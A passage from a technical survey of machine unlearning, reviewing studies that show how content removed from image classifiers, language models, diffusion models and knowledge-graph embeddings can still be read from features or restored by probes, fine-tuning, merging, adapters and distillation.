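Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran much the same test on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. Their retrained reference scored 77.35%, compared with 45.14% for Yong and colleagues. Some of the difference may come from the choice of class and from how the probe was trained, since Yong and colleagues trained theirs for only ten passes at a low learning rate. R therefore depends on the probe as well as the base model. The 0.72 for POUR-P comes from one probe, and a better-trained one could raise both U and R.

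Gao and colleagues also varied the dataset and the number of forgotten classes. The table shows the probe accuracy they measured on those classes, with excess recovery in brackets. Random labelling trains the model on randomly chosen wrong labels for the forgotten images. SCRUB trains the model to diverge from the original on those images and match it on the rest.

| Dataset and classes removed | Original | Retrained | Random labelling | SCRUB |
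|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 (0.91) | 74.8 (−0.15) |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.0 | 67.3 | 90.3 (0.86) | 78.2 (0.41) |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 79.0 (none) | 72.4 (none) |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 (0.74) | 66.9 (0.40) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 58.0 (0.81) | 56.0 (0.67) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 57.8 (0.77) | 56.9 (0.74) |

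When one CIFAR-100 class was removed, the reference scored higher than the original, so the ratio is not meaningful. Removing 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes produced the widest gap between the original and the reference, and both methods left about three-quarters of that gap. SCRUB did well when a single CIFAR-10 class was removed, a result that appears in both studies, but not in this harder case.

Their explanation starts from a pattern called neural collapse. When a classifier trains until it makes almost no errors, the features of each class tend to gather around the class mean. The means spread as far apart as they can, and the head's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean. The head then picks the class whose weights have the largest inner product with the features.

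Gao and colleagues prove that if the class means stay fixed while a gradient-ascent method removes class k, the weights for class k become −(1 − γ)μₖ, where μₖ is its mean, and the weights for each retained class i become proportional to αμᵢ + βμₖ. The constants α, β and γ all lie between 0 and 1.

With ten classes and means of length 1, any two different means have an inner product of −1/9. If α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, every retained class scores −0.9/9 + 0.1 = 0 on an image of the forgotten class, while the forgotten class scores −0.9, so the head never picks it. On an image of a retained class, the correct class scores 0.89 and the next highest scores 0.1. The head gives the outputs the developer wanted, although the features have not changed.

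Gao and colleagues let seven unlearning methods change only the model's head, leaving its features fixed. When removing one CIFAR-10 class, all seven reduced accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the others above 93%. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that unlearning with all layers trainable produced features much like those from unlearning with only the last layer trainable.

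Gao and colleagues propose preventing this shortcut by setting each class's head weights to the current mean of that class's features at every stage of unlearning. The head weights can then no longer move away from the forgotten class's features, so training can lower accuracy on that class only by changing the features. Combined with UNSIR, this method cut probe accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 85.3% to 31.2%, far below the reference, and left accuracy on the other classes at 91.8%.

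However, the models' outputs now show less forgetting. The UNSIR model's own answers were right on 12.9% of the forgotten class, up from 0.5%. With random labelling the figure was 80.7%, so the model had hardly forgotten the class. The paper's table shows the remedy beating the retrained reference on feature-level forgetting in 19 of 30 combinations of method and forgetting task, although the paper describes it as doing so consistently. Only UNSIR beat the reference in all six tasks.

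### Reading answers from a language model's layers

A fact usually takes several tokens to state, so a classifier that picks one label is a poor test for a language model. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a text-generating decoder for each layer, which is how they got 2005 from a model whose output was 2004. Each decoder starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer. It is trained on 80% of the forget set's questions and answers, with the loss computed only on the answer tokens, and then generates free-form answers to the remaining 20% of the questions.

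The experiments used three benchmarks, including TOFU and MUSE-News. TOFU asks questions about invented authors. Its forget set had 400 questions about 20 authors, and a separate model judged whether each generated answer implied the correct one. With almost every unlearning method, more information leaked from the model's hidden layers than from its outputs. MUSE-News tests whether a model can continue news articles word for word and answer questions about them. Three of the methods, including NPO, scored 0.3 or less on word-for-word continuation, compared with 56.3 for the original model, but decoders on several layers still recovered a substantial amount of the text.

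For the biology part of WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice options and had a language model grade free-form answers. Models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO or a simplified version of NPO leaked almost nothing through their outputs, yet the decoders again recovered substantial content.

RMU did worse under these decoders than its earlier results suggested. On the multiple-choice questions it had the lowest accuracy, 31.2%, against 42.5% for NPO. *The WMDP Benchmark* also reported that linear probes on the layers of RMU models did poorly. But such a probe only chooses among four options, so a method can defeat it by scrambling the ranking of a few candidate tokens at one position, even if the rest of the answer can still be decoded.

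The generative decoder is little more than a linear layer, so its advantage doesn't come from being a more complicated probe. It trains on every token of the answer, and when it generates, each new token goes back through the frozen layers, which can supply the next part of the information they retain. The linear result may be more relevant to the abstract-sorting team from the introduction, who want only a few labels. A team that attaches a new text decoder has more reason to worry that the removed capability will return.

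These experiments have no retrained reference, so they can't measure excess recovery. TOFU also has 20 questions per author. If the split ignores authors, the decoder has already seen other answers about the same author for most held-out questions, and an answer about a novelist's books can reveal the genre. On WMDP, general biology knowledge may again account for some of the score. The gap between layers and outputs is real, but it is uncertain how much of it is removed knowledge.

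Reisizadeh and colleagues also built a method, PARS, that trains against such decoders. It adds a term to the usual objective:

minimise L_forget + αL_retain − (β/|P|) L_probe

Here P is a set of chosen layers, and L_probe is the total loss of the best decoders for those layers on forget-set text. Training first fits decoders to recover the text from the current features, then updates the model to raise their loss. Ordinary unlearning only has to prevent recovery through the model's own head, while PARS must also prevent it through new heads. PARS used four layers in each model and added about two hours to runs that otherwise took one or two.

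On TOFU, the model still gave 13.0% of the forgotten answers after PARS, compared with 18.6% after NPO and 26.7% before unlearning. On MUSE-News, all the better methods started near zero for word-for-word continuation, but after 75 steps of training on a small part of the forget set, PARS rose to 26.8 and the best of the others to 39.5. PARS therefore reduces recovery but leaves much of the forgotten content in the model. Its leak@64 score on TOFU, which measures how much forgotten content reappears within 64 sampled answers, was still 73.7, compared with 84.3 before unlearning. PARS also trains against the kind of decoder that motivated it, and a different kind might recover more.

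### Why behaviour changes first

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, offer an explanation for the gap between outputs and features. They trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar. A starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, giving 16 tokens. In their main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only three of the six and tracked what happened to the other three.

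At the start, half of the expansions the model generated were ones that fine-tuning had dropped, but that share soon fell to nearly zero. The features for a dropped expansion stayed almost identical to those for its surviving synonyms, and began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training.

The fine-tuning data never contain the dropped expansions, so repeated updates lower their probability. The model can produce this drop by using its existing features differently. Once the outputs fit the new data, nothing pushes the old features in any particular direction, and they decay only because random differences between batches keep shifting the weights.

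Luo and colleagues tested this by varying the learning rate η. Under a steady push, t updates move a weight by about ηt. Random updates partly cancel, so t of them move it by about η√t. Covering a distance d therefore takes about d/η steady updates or (d/η)² random ones. If suppression comes from a steady push and feature loss from random updates, cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression ten times slower and feature loss a hundred times slower. Across three learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0003, the behaviour curves lined up when the researchers rescaled time by η, and the feature curves lined up when they rescaled it by η².

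In a second test, they dropped a token from the loss once its score had fallen far enough below the top score, so training no longer acted on expansions that were already suppressed. The features still decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values did not affect the suppression but could preserve the features for the whole run. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made the features disappear sooner.

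Something similar happened with real text. A model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone stopped writing French long before step 100. Its features for French sentences deteriorated only after step 100, and until then brief retraining restored its French. In two larger models for writing code, the output disappeared before the features deteriorated only in some cases.

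This was ordinary fine-tuning on narrower data, and a method like RMU, which changes the features directly, may not behave the same way. But the account fits methods that work through the outputs. Gao and colleagues saw accuracy on a forgotten class fall to zero within the first few updates of random labelling, while probe accuracy hardly changed for the rest of the run. Unlearning runs are also short, which leaves little time for slow drift. Pseudo-labelling took Kim and colleagues 30 minutes, compared with 4,667 minutes for retraining.

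### What the probe contributes

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, even if the base model retained nothing. Gao and colleagues' reference model, retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, reached 77% on that class this way. Reporting only the 92.5% for random labelling would therefore overstate what the unlearned model retained, because any decent base model would provide much of that score.

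Comparing with the reference solves that problem. A head with many weights can also memorise its training examples, which held-out data address. Kim and colleagues used both safeguards. Yong and colleagues had the reference but describe no held-out images for their probe, and Reisizadeh and colleagues had held-out questions but no reference.

For image classes, held-out data can't replace the reference, since a probe can learn what airplanes look like from some photographs and recognise them in others. But one invented author's birthplace can't be inferred from another's, so if a decoder regularly gets such arbitrary facts right for authors missing from its training data, the facts must have been in the features.

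Luo and colleagues used a neater design, fitting a linear probe only to sentences made from surviving expansions and testing it on dropped ones. The probe could therefore succeed only if the frozen model still gave dropped expansions much the same features as their synonyms. Its accuracy stayed near 100% long after the model had stopped generating the dropped expansions. A researcher could try the same on TOFU by training the decoder on the retained authors and testing it on the forgotten ones.

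A model may not use content that can be read from its features, but in the artificial grammar, at least, it did. Luo and colleagues put dropped expansions in the context and measured how well the model predicted a next token that followed the surviving rules. Its predictions stayed close to the best possible until the features began to decay.

When a team replaces the head, whether the old head used the content matters little, because the new one will use whatever lowers its own loss. The bird identifier benefits from leftover bird features, but a head for an unrelated task may give them almost no weight. Similarly, a classifier can still recover gender from debiased word embeddings, but this doesn't show whether a system built on those embeddings uses it.

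Probe accuracy is also a poor predictor of relearning. SSD and POUR-D had the same probe accuracy, 70.24%, but in Yong and colleagues' relearning test, SSD took 25 to 35 passes to get back to 90%, while POUR-D took 15 or 16 in two runs and didn't get there in the third. The successful runs were all faster than those of the retrained models, which needed at least 44 passes. Amnesiac had a higher probe accuracy, 74.68%, but never reached 90% in three attempts.

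## Experiments with adapters and further training

A probe doesn't change the base model's weights, but fine-tuning the model or training an adapter changes how the whole system computes. The new training data may be harmless, related to the removed content, or the removed content itself. Related facts are the difficult case, because one fact can sometimes reveal another.

### Training only on retained images

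In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning on harmless data, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and then made it unlearn 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures in the training data. They chose atypical airplanes, which a classifier often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on only the retained images and measured its accuracy on the forgotten ones.

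After unlearning with SCRUB, random relabelling or Circuit Breakers (a relative of RMU that pushes forget-set features away from their original directions), the models correctly classified about 50% of the 500 forgotten airplanes. After further training on only retained images, they classified nearly 100% correctly. A model retrained without the 500 airplanes scored just under 50% on them both before and after the further training. If the original model's accuracy was close to 100%, excess recovery rose from about 0 to about 1.

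The starting point is 50%, not 0%, because the models were meant to keep recognising airplanes. A model retrained on the other 4,500 pictures can identify about half of the odd ones, so unlearning should remove only what the original model had memorised about the other half. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this untraining, so the result does not directly apply to removing a whole class or a field of biology.

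The experiment is uninformative with typical airplanes because the retrained reference recognises nearly all of them. The same is true of randomly chosen airplanes, which are mostly typical.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a forget set of 500 atypical images drawn from all ten classes. Many unlearned models again rose to nearly 100% accuracy. The reference model's accuracy stayed very low, even when the new training data included 100 of the forgotten images, because training on one atypical image does little to help a model classify another. In the airplane experiment, forgotten images did help the reference model somewhat.

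Recovery was also a little weaker when the researchers used test images the model had never trained on as the harmless data, instead of the retained images. A downstream team usually brings its own data, so it may see less recovery than the main result suggests.

The pattern held for a larger network and two other image datasets. Accuracy on the forgotten images did not recover under quantisation, and stayed at its unlearned level until the precision fell to about 8 bits, where the models stopped working. Quantisation does restore removed knowledge in some language models, though. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect this happens because unlearning changes each weight of a very large model so little that rounding returns it to its old value.

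### How far the weights move, and which ones

Their explanation concerns where unlearning leaves the weights. Let θ₀ be the original model's weights and θᵤ the unlearned model's. One measure is the distance ‖θᵤ − θ₀‖, the square root of the summed squared changes. Another is the accuracy of the models along the straight line

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

as t goes from 0 to 1. On the line from the original to a retrained model, accuracy collapses partway, even though both began from the same random weights. On the line to a SCRUB model it does not, so further training can carry that model back towards the original without passing through a worse one. SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers all moved the weights only a short distance, and all three recovered almost completely.

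Two remedies follow from this. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. The other method trains on the retain set with an extra term that pushes the weights away from θ₀. Models trained with either method resisted recovery much better than those trained with earlier methods, but the most resistant models had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. A third method, which put a barrier on the line between the two models without moving the weights far, produced less resistance. TAR, a defence designed to make language models resist recovery through further training, added no resistance here.

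Distance can't be the whole explanation, because enough random noise will move a model's weights a long way and destroy the model. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights move. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so the gradient for each weight includes its input as a factor. Suppose unlearning changes a weight whose input is 2 on forgotten text and 0 on retained text. The gradient is 0 on retained text, so training on that text leaves the weight where unlearning put it. If the input were 1 on retained text, the same training could push the weight back. Training on forgotten text can also push it back, because the input there is 2.

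They turn this into a score, FRAG, which is high when an edit falls on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned language models, the rank correlation with the amount of content that returned was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for FRAG. (A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher value always went with less return.) Without the models made by their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74. But FRAG mainly separates selective edits from diffuse ones and ranks the common diffuse methods only coarsely.

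The same experiments compare further training on harmless data with further training on forgotten data. Chen and colleagues made LLaMA-3.2-3B, an open language model, unlearn facts about fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark, then trained it on retained data, forgotten data or both. The table gives extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model can complete a forgotten answer from less of its beginning. FRP, their pruning method, zeroes the weights that are important for the forgotten data.

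| Model | After unlearning | After retained data | After forgotten data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| Gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| FRP | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 |

The retrained reference hardly improves, even after brief training on the forgotten answers. Most of the rise in the other models is therefore relearning. RMU starts below the reference and ends far above every other method once the data include both kinds of text. In a smaller version of the same model, training on retained data alone raised RMU from 0.105 to 0.412, so a method's resistance in one model does not reliably predict its resistance in another.

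After unlearning by gradient ascent, training on retained data restored more forgotten content than training on the forgotten data did. Gradient ascent had cut the model's general usefulness score to 0.384. Training on retained data raised it to 0.671, while training on forgotten data raised it only to 0.548. Some of the forgotten content probably returned because training repaired damage that had kept the model from answering anything well. FRP best resisted the return of forgotten content, but its usefulness score after unlearning was 0.499, compared with 0.658 for the reference.

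### Topics and sentence forms

In 2024, Deeb and Roger trained unlearned language models on some of the removed facts and tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Deeb and Roger also undid the unlearning of business questions from MMLU by training on other subjects, such as chemistry.

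Further training can restore removed content even when the new data is on an unrelated topic. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, had compared relearning data of high, medium and low relevance and found that closer topics restored more. But the sets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best score each one reached, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

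They then used TOFU to compare the effects of topic and sentence form in the training data. The base model, Llama-2-7b-chat, had to forget ten invented authors, and the test questions asked for the authors' full names. One question asked for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The topical training set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The syntactic set contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the test.

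Training on the syntactic questions consistently restored more names than training on the topical questions, even though only the topical questions contain the missing names. In a model unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the topical set restored no names, even with prolonged training, while the syntactic set restored some within a few updates. In a model unlearned with SCRUB, the syntactic set restored all the names. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) reports that a retrained model regains none of these facts under such training, so the names must have survived unlearning.

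However, the two sets differ in more than form. The syntactic questions come from the retain set, while the topical ones are about forgotten authors and were targets of unlearning. A cleaner comparison would use both sentence forms for both groups of authors.

Yoon and colleagues found a plausible mechanism for the return of unlearned names. They split each answer into a template ("The full name of the fictitious author born in ... is") and the keywords that complete it, such as the name. During unlearning, the loss on the template rose faster than the loss on the name, so the model had mostly learned not to begin the sentence. Training on other authors' names restores the template, and the model then completes it with the original name again.

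If so, varying the wording of the forget set should make unlearning target the names. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget-set questions with GPT-4o and repeated the unlearning. After 50 steps, the syntactic set no longer restored any names. Forgetting also took fewer steps, so the model kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain. Its ROUGE score on the retained authors was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original wording.

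LoRA adapters restored forgotten names faster and more fully than training all the weights did, although they contain far fewer trainable numbers. An adapter's small size therefore doesn't make it safe for the veterinary team to use. If the template account is right, screening the veterinary data for dangerous topics would not be enough, because harmless questions written in the style of the forget set could bring back the removed knowledge.

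### Arithmetic and biology

In one experiment, six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another open language model, received further training on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems unrelated to weapons. Scores on the WMDP biology questions rose for all six. The RMU version's score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, even though its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 59.2%. The score of a version trained to answer "I don't know" rose by only 5.2 points.

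For the gradient-difference version, MMLU rose from 24.9% to 54.7% along with the biology score, so the model may simply have recovered its general abilities. That explanation is less plausible for the other five models whose biology scores rose. However, two of those five wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so their higher scores on four-option questions don't show that they know biology.

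A check of written answers exposed the same weakness in the benchmark. It mainly covered a different intervention, which deletes one direction from the activations of two RMU-type models. Where the deletion changed the models' choice, only 40 to 47% of the recovered answers came with reasoning that supported them. A smaller check after the arithmetic training showed a similar pattern. But even on questions the models had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63% of the answers had sound reasoning, so much of the unsound reasoning came from damage during unlearning. As in *The WMDP Benchmark*, there was no retrained reference, so the excess recovery is unknown.

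### Erased faces and objects in image generators

Results are easier to see in image generators, because a viewer or a classifier can check whether the erased subject is in the picture. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion, an open model that draws images from text prompts. They then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The figures are the percentages of generated images that a classifier identified as showing the erased celebrity or object, or as unsafe.

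| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 | – | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 40.3 | 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
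| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

The celebrity result hardly needs a retrained reference, because pictures of other people cannot teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like. The unsafe-content result is weaker because the category is vague and most methods had removed only part of it. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe modest resurgence for MACE in all four of their tasks, but MACE's rate for objects fell slightly.

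The fourth task was to erase Iron Man. He reappeared in 10 to 37% of images for every method except UCE, for which the rate was zero. Some models also drew erased objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In one case, a model that was meant to lose automobiles but keep airplanes drew an automobile when prompted for an airplane.

The methods that held up best, UCE and MACE, don't rely on gradient training alone. UCE uses a formula to edit the layers that connect words to the image, so that a celebrity's name leads to something generic such as "a person". MACE combines a formula with LoRA training. ESD, by contrast, trains the generator until a prompt naming the concept works like an empty prompt. After UCE, further training with a LoRA adapter brought nothing back, and training all the weights brought back only a little. For a MACE model that had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps with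 250 images were enough to partly restore the ability to generate them.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a linear denoising model and conclude that any overlap between the new data and the erased concept makes some return inevitable. In this model, a matrix W estimates the noise in a corrupted image, and erasure sets W's output to zero along the concept's directions. If P is the projection onto those directions, the first gradient of the squared error is

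P∇L = −2√(1 − α) P

where 1 − α is the share of noise in the input. The new images do not appear in this expression. The model gets the same initial push whether or not they resemble the erased concept, and the push only teaches it to estimate noise in those directions again. So the analysis can explain why the erased part of W does not stay at zero, but not why a particular face returns.

Other experiments train on the erased concept itself. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) started from a few images of nudity and trained small LoRA adapters for models that had unlearned it. They measured how often each model produced nudity on a standard set of prompts, as a percentage of the original model's rate. With the adapters, this rose from 20.4% to 68.3% for the model unlearned with ESD, from 21.8% to 36.6% for UCE, from 9.2% to 24.7% for MACE, and from 1.4%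 to 9.2% for SalUn. The SHS model stayed at zero, but its ordinary images were also much worse than the original's, so it may have been too damaged to relearn anything.

These rates can't distinguish relearning from new learning, because the adapters were trained on examples and there was no comparison model that had never learned the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that ordinary personalisation, which teaches a generator a new subject from a few pictures, can reactivate erased concepts.

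### Which facts return in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Ada, works at, Acme). An embedding model gives each entity and relation a vector, or row, and scores a triple from its three rows. In the models Fazel and colleagues study, a low score means the model predicts that the triple is true. Because each fact uses only three rows, one can calculate how training on one fact will change the score of another.

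Suppose Ada's row has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 raises the scores of both her employer and her birthplace by 1, while raising the second by 1 raises only the employer's score. To make the model forget the employer, an unlearning method adds (1, 1) to the row. This raises the employer's score by 2, but it also raises the birthplace's score by 1, which makes the model less confident in the correct birthplace. Later training on the birthplace repairs this by subtracting 1 from the first number, which also lowers the employer's score by 1. That undoes half the forgetting without any training on Ada's employer. Adding (0, 2) instead would have raised the employer's score by 2 and left the birthplace's score unchanged, so later training would have had nothing to repair.

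The general calculation uses the tangent kernel, which is the inner product of two facts' score gradients. In the example, the gradients are (1, 1) for the employer and (1, 0) for the birthplace, so the kernel is 1. The kernel is 0 when two facts share no rows. It plays the same role as the inner product of features in Dolgova and colleagues' analysis of a single step on a new head, but here the shared rows change too.

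Let Φ hold the gradients of the facts in the new training data, one per row, and r the amounts by which unlearning raised their scores. Fazel and colleagues predict that further training will change the weights by

Δθ = −Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + σI)⁻¹r

where σ is smaller for longer training. A forgotten fact returns most if its gradient lines up with Δθ so that its score falls. In a simplified version of the model, the part of the edit along a direction that affects the new facts with strength λ shrinks to σ/(λ + σ) of its size. If σ is 1, a direction with λ = 9 keeps 10% of the edit, and one with λ = 0.1 keeps 91%.

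The experiment used FB15k-237, a graph of 14,541 entities, with 10% of the training facts in the forget set. It measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position at which the model ranks the correct answer. After unlearning with GraphDPO, an existing method, ordinary further training raised this score for the forgotten facts by 0.079. The score of the reference model, which was retrained without those facts, also rose, by 0.035, because facts in a graph help predict one another. Nearly half of the apparent return was therefore legitimate inference. The remaining 0.044 was 76% of the original gap between the full model and the reference.

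Fazel and colleagues swapped groups of rows between models from before and after the training and traced the return to the entity rows, not the relation rows. The return also didn't depend on old data, since training only on true facts that no model had seen still produced 68% of GraphDPO's excess.

The paper's own method, KAU, predicts Δθ during unlearning and chooses edits that should survive that change. It cut the excess to 0.022, or 37% of the gap. In a controlled comparison, leaving out the prediction more than doubled the excess, from 0.011 to 0.025. Weight distortion, one of the remedies that worked for image classifiers, was the only alternative that did no better than plain forgetting. Predicting which edits later training will reverse seems to help more than moving all the weights, at least when facts share so few weights.

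The repair mechanism could also operate in language models, although the formula is a linear approximation to a short run of training and a language model has no separate row for each entity. This would explain why gradient ascent, which damages retained knowledge, is so easy to reverse with retained data.

### Merging, and adapters made for another base

Each point on the line between the original model θ₀ and the unlearned model θᵤ is a weighted average of the two, and therefore a merged model. For SCRUB, moving along this line from θᵤ to θ₀ brings back what the model had learned from the forgotten images, without accuracy collapsing on the way. A team that averages an unlearned model with its original to regain a lost skill may therefore regain the removed content too. *Model Merging* (2026) describes such averaging as a common way to restore general skills after aggressive fine-tuning.

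Averaging a model's weights with those of its base model does not always reduce forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that it did not for Qwen 2.5 Coder, a language model specialised for programming. The paper suggests that the two sets of weights were too far apart, which fits with the role of distance in the image experiments.

Merging can also combine removals. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) merges versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One version had forgotten ships and another airplanes. The merged model had forgotten both, even though each parent could still recognize the class that the other had lost. Adding a third version that had forgotten cats also worked, but the merged model did worse on most other classes. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual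 learning* (2025) offers a possible explanation, that merging preserves knowledge the parents share and can disrupt knowledge that only one of them has. If that is right, merging an unlearned model with several relatives that all kept the content should be more likely to bring it back than merging with one.

An adapter made for the original model and attached to the unlearned one is a different case. If the adapter adds a fixed change Δ, the finished system has the weights

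θᵤ + Δ = (θ₀ + Δ) + (θᵤ − θ₀)

which is the adapted original plus the whole unlearning edit. An adapter trained on the unlearned model can learn to reverse part of that edit, because doing so repairs damage to retained knowledge. An adapter trained on the original had no such damage to repair. It would bring content back only if Δ happened to oppose the edit or if its own training data contained the content. The repair account therefore predicts less return from the older adapter. Attaching both kinds to the same unlearned model, and to a retrained one, would test this directly.

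### Models that never saw the content

The retrained references above are small examples of another approach, filtering the training data before the model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for language models. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than the unlearned models in the comparison could withstand. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

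Filtering also does not prevent a model from inferring the missing facts. The knowledge-graph reference model was never trained on the facts to be forgotten, yet it inferred some of them from related facts. Developers must also know what to leave out before pretraining begins, so filtering cannot help with an existing model. For such a model, Lee and colleagues instead train a new student on the outputs of an unlearned teacher.

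## Experiments that distil a student from an unlearned teacher

If a teacher's outputs no longer express the removed content, a student that starts from random weights should have nothing to recover. Lee and colleagues tested this on models small enough to pretrain from scratch, so they could compare each student with a model that had never learned the content.

### Two students of the same oracle

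The first experiment used the oracle as the teacher. No unlearning method could give a student better outputs to imitate, so any hidden content in the student had to come from the student's starting weights.

In the language version, the retain set was English web text and the forget set was Korean. The original model had about 100 million parameters and was a scaled-down version of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. It trained on about 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The oracle had the same design but trained on about 1 billion tokens, all English.

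The arithmetic version used models of about 300 million parameters, each trained on roughly 100 million tokens of English text and arithmetic problems. The original model learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text replacing the multiplication and division problems. Some problems were equations and others were short stories about marbles or cookies. No factor was larger than 20, so the multiplication table had only 400 entries.

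Two students then learned to imitate the oracle's probabilities for each next token. If the oracle gives a token probability p and the student gives it q, the loss is

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

summed over the vocabulary, which is zero only when the two agree on every token. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both trained on text from the retain and forget sets. They therefore saw plenty of Korean, but their targets were the guesses of a model that didn't know the language. The loss approached zero for both.

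Lee and colleagues then tested relearning by training the oracle and both students on the forget set for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic). They repeated each run at ten learning rates and used the best score across those rates at each point in training. The student with random starting weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle, while the student that started from the original model relearned much faster at every learning rate.

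The students' outputs did not show this difference. At the first relearning step, both students received almost the same correction, but its effect depended on their internals, as in Dolgova and colleagues' result for a new head. The weights that once predicted Korean presumably still held features for Korean words, although this is inferred from the speed of relearning, not measured with a probe.

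An unlearning method could therefore reproduce the oracle's outputs almost perfectly and still leave a model that relearns quickly. But the experiment tested only one such method, training the original weights on outputs, so it doesn't show that every edit to existing weights must fail.

### Replacing the oracle with an unlearned teacher

Because a developer who had an oracle could simply release it, Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle in their second experiment with the original model after unlearning by gradient difference (GradDiff), entropy maximisation (MaxEnt) or RMU. They trained a student of the same size, starting from random weights, on that teacher's probabilities for the original pretraining data. They call this method Unlearn-and-Distill.

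The student trained for as many steps as the original model, so the method saves little compute. It does save labelling, because unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data and distillation needed none.

The unlearning methods impaired the teachers' Korean in different ways. The original model's average loss on Korean was 3.47. MaxEnt raised it to 12.4, close to the 12.5 that would come from giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. GradDiff raised it above 30, which means the model had become very confident in wrong tokens. Under both methods, the English loss stayed near its original value of 4.94. RMU did worse on both languages, raising the Korean loss only to 7.27 and the English loss to 5.46 even at the lowest learning rate tried.

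All the distilled students relearned more slowly than the unlearned models that had taught them, and some came close to the model trained on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic:

| Model | Addition and subtraction correct | Multiplication and division correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MaxEnt teacher | 80% | 1.3% |
| RMU teacher | 62% | 6.8% |

The student of the RMU teacher still resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but by a smaller margin. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's poor balance between forgetting and retaining. The teacher still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, so it must have given some correct products a high probability, and the student trained repeatedly on those probabilities. The teacher had also lost much of its permitted arithmetic, and the student copied that loss. One weak teacher isn't enough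 to tell which fault mattered more.

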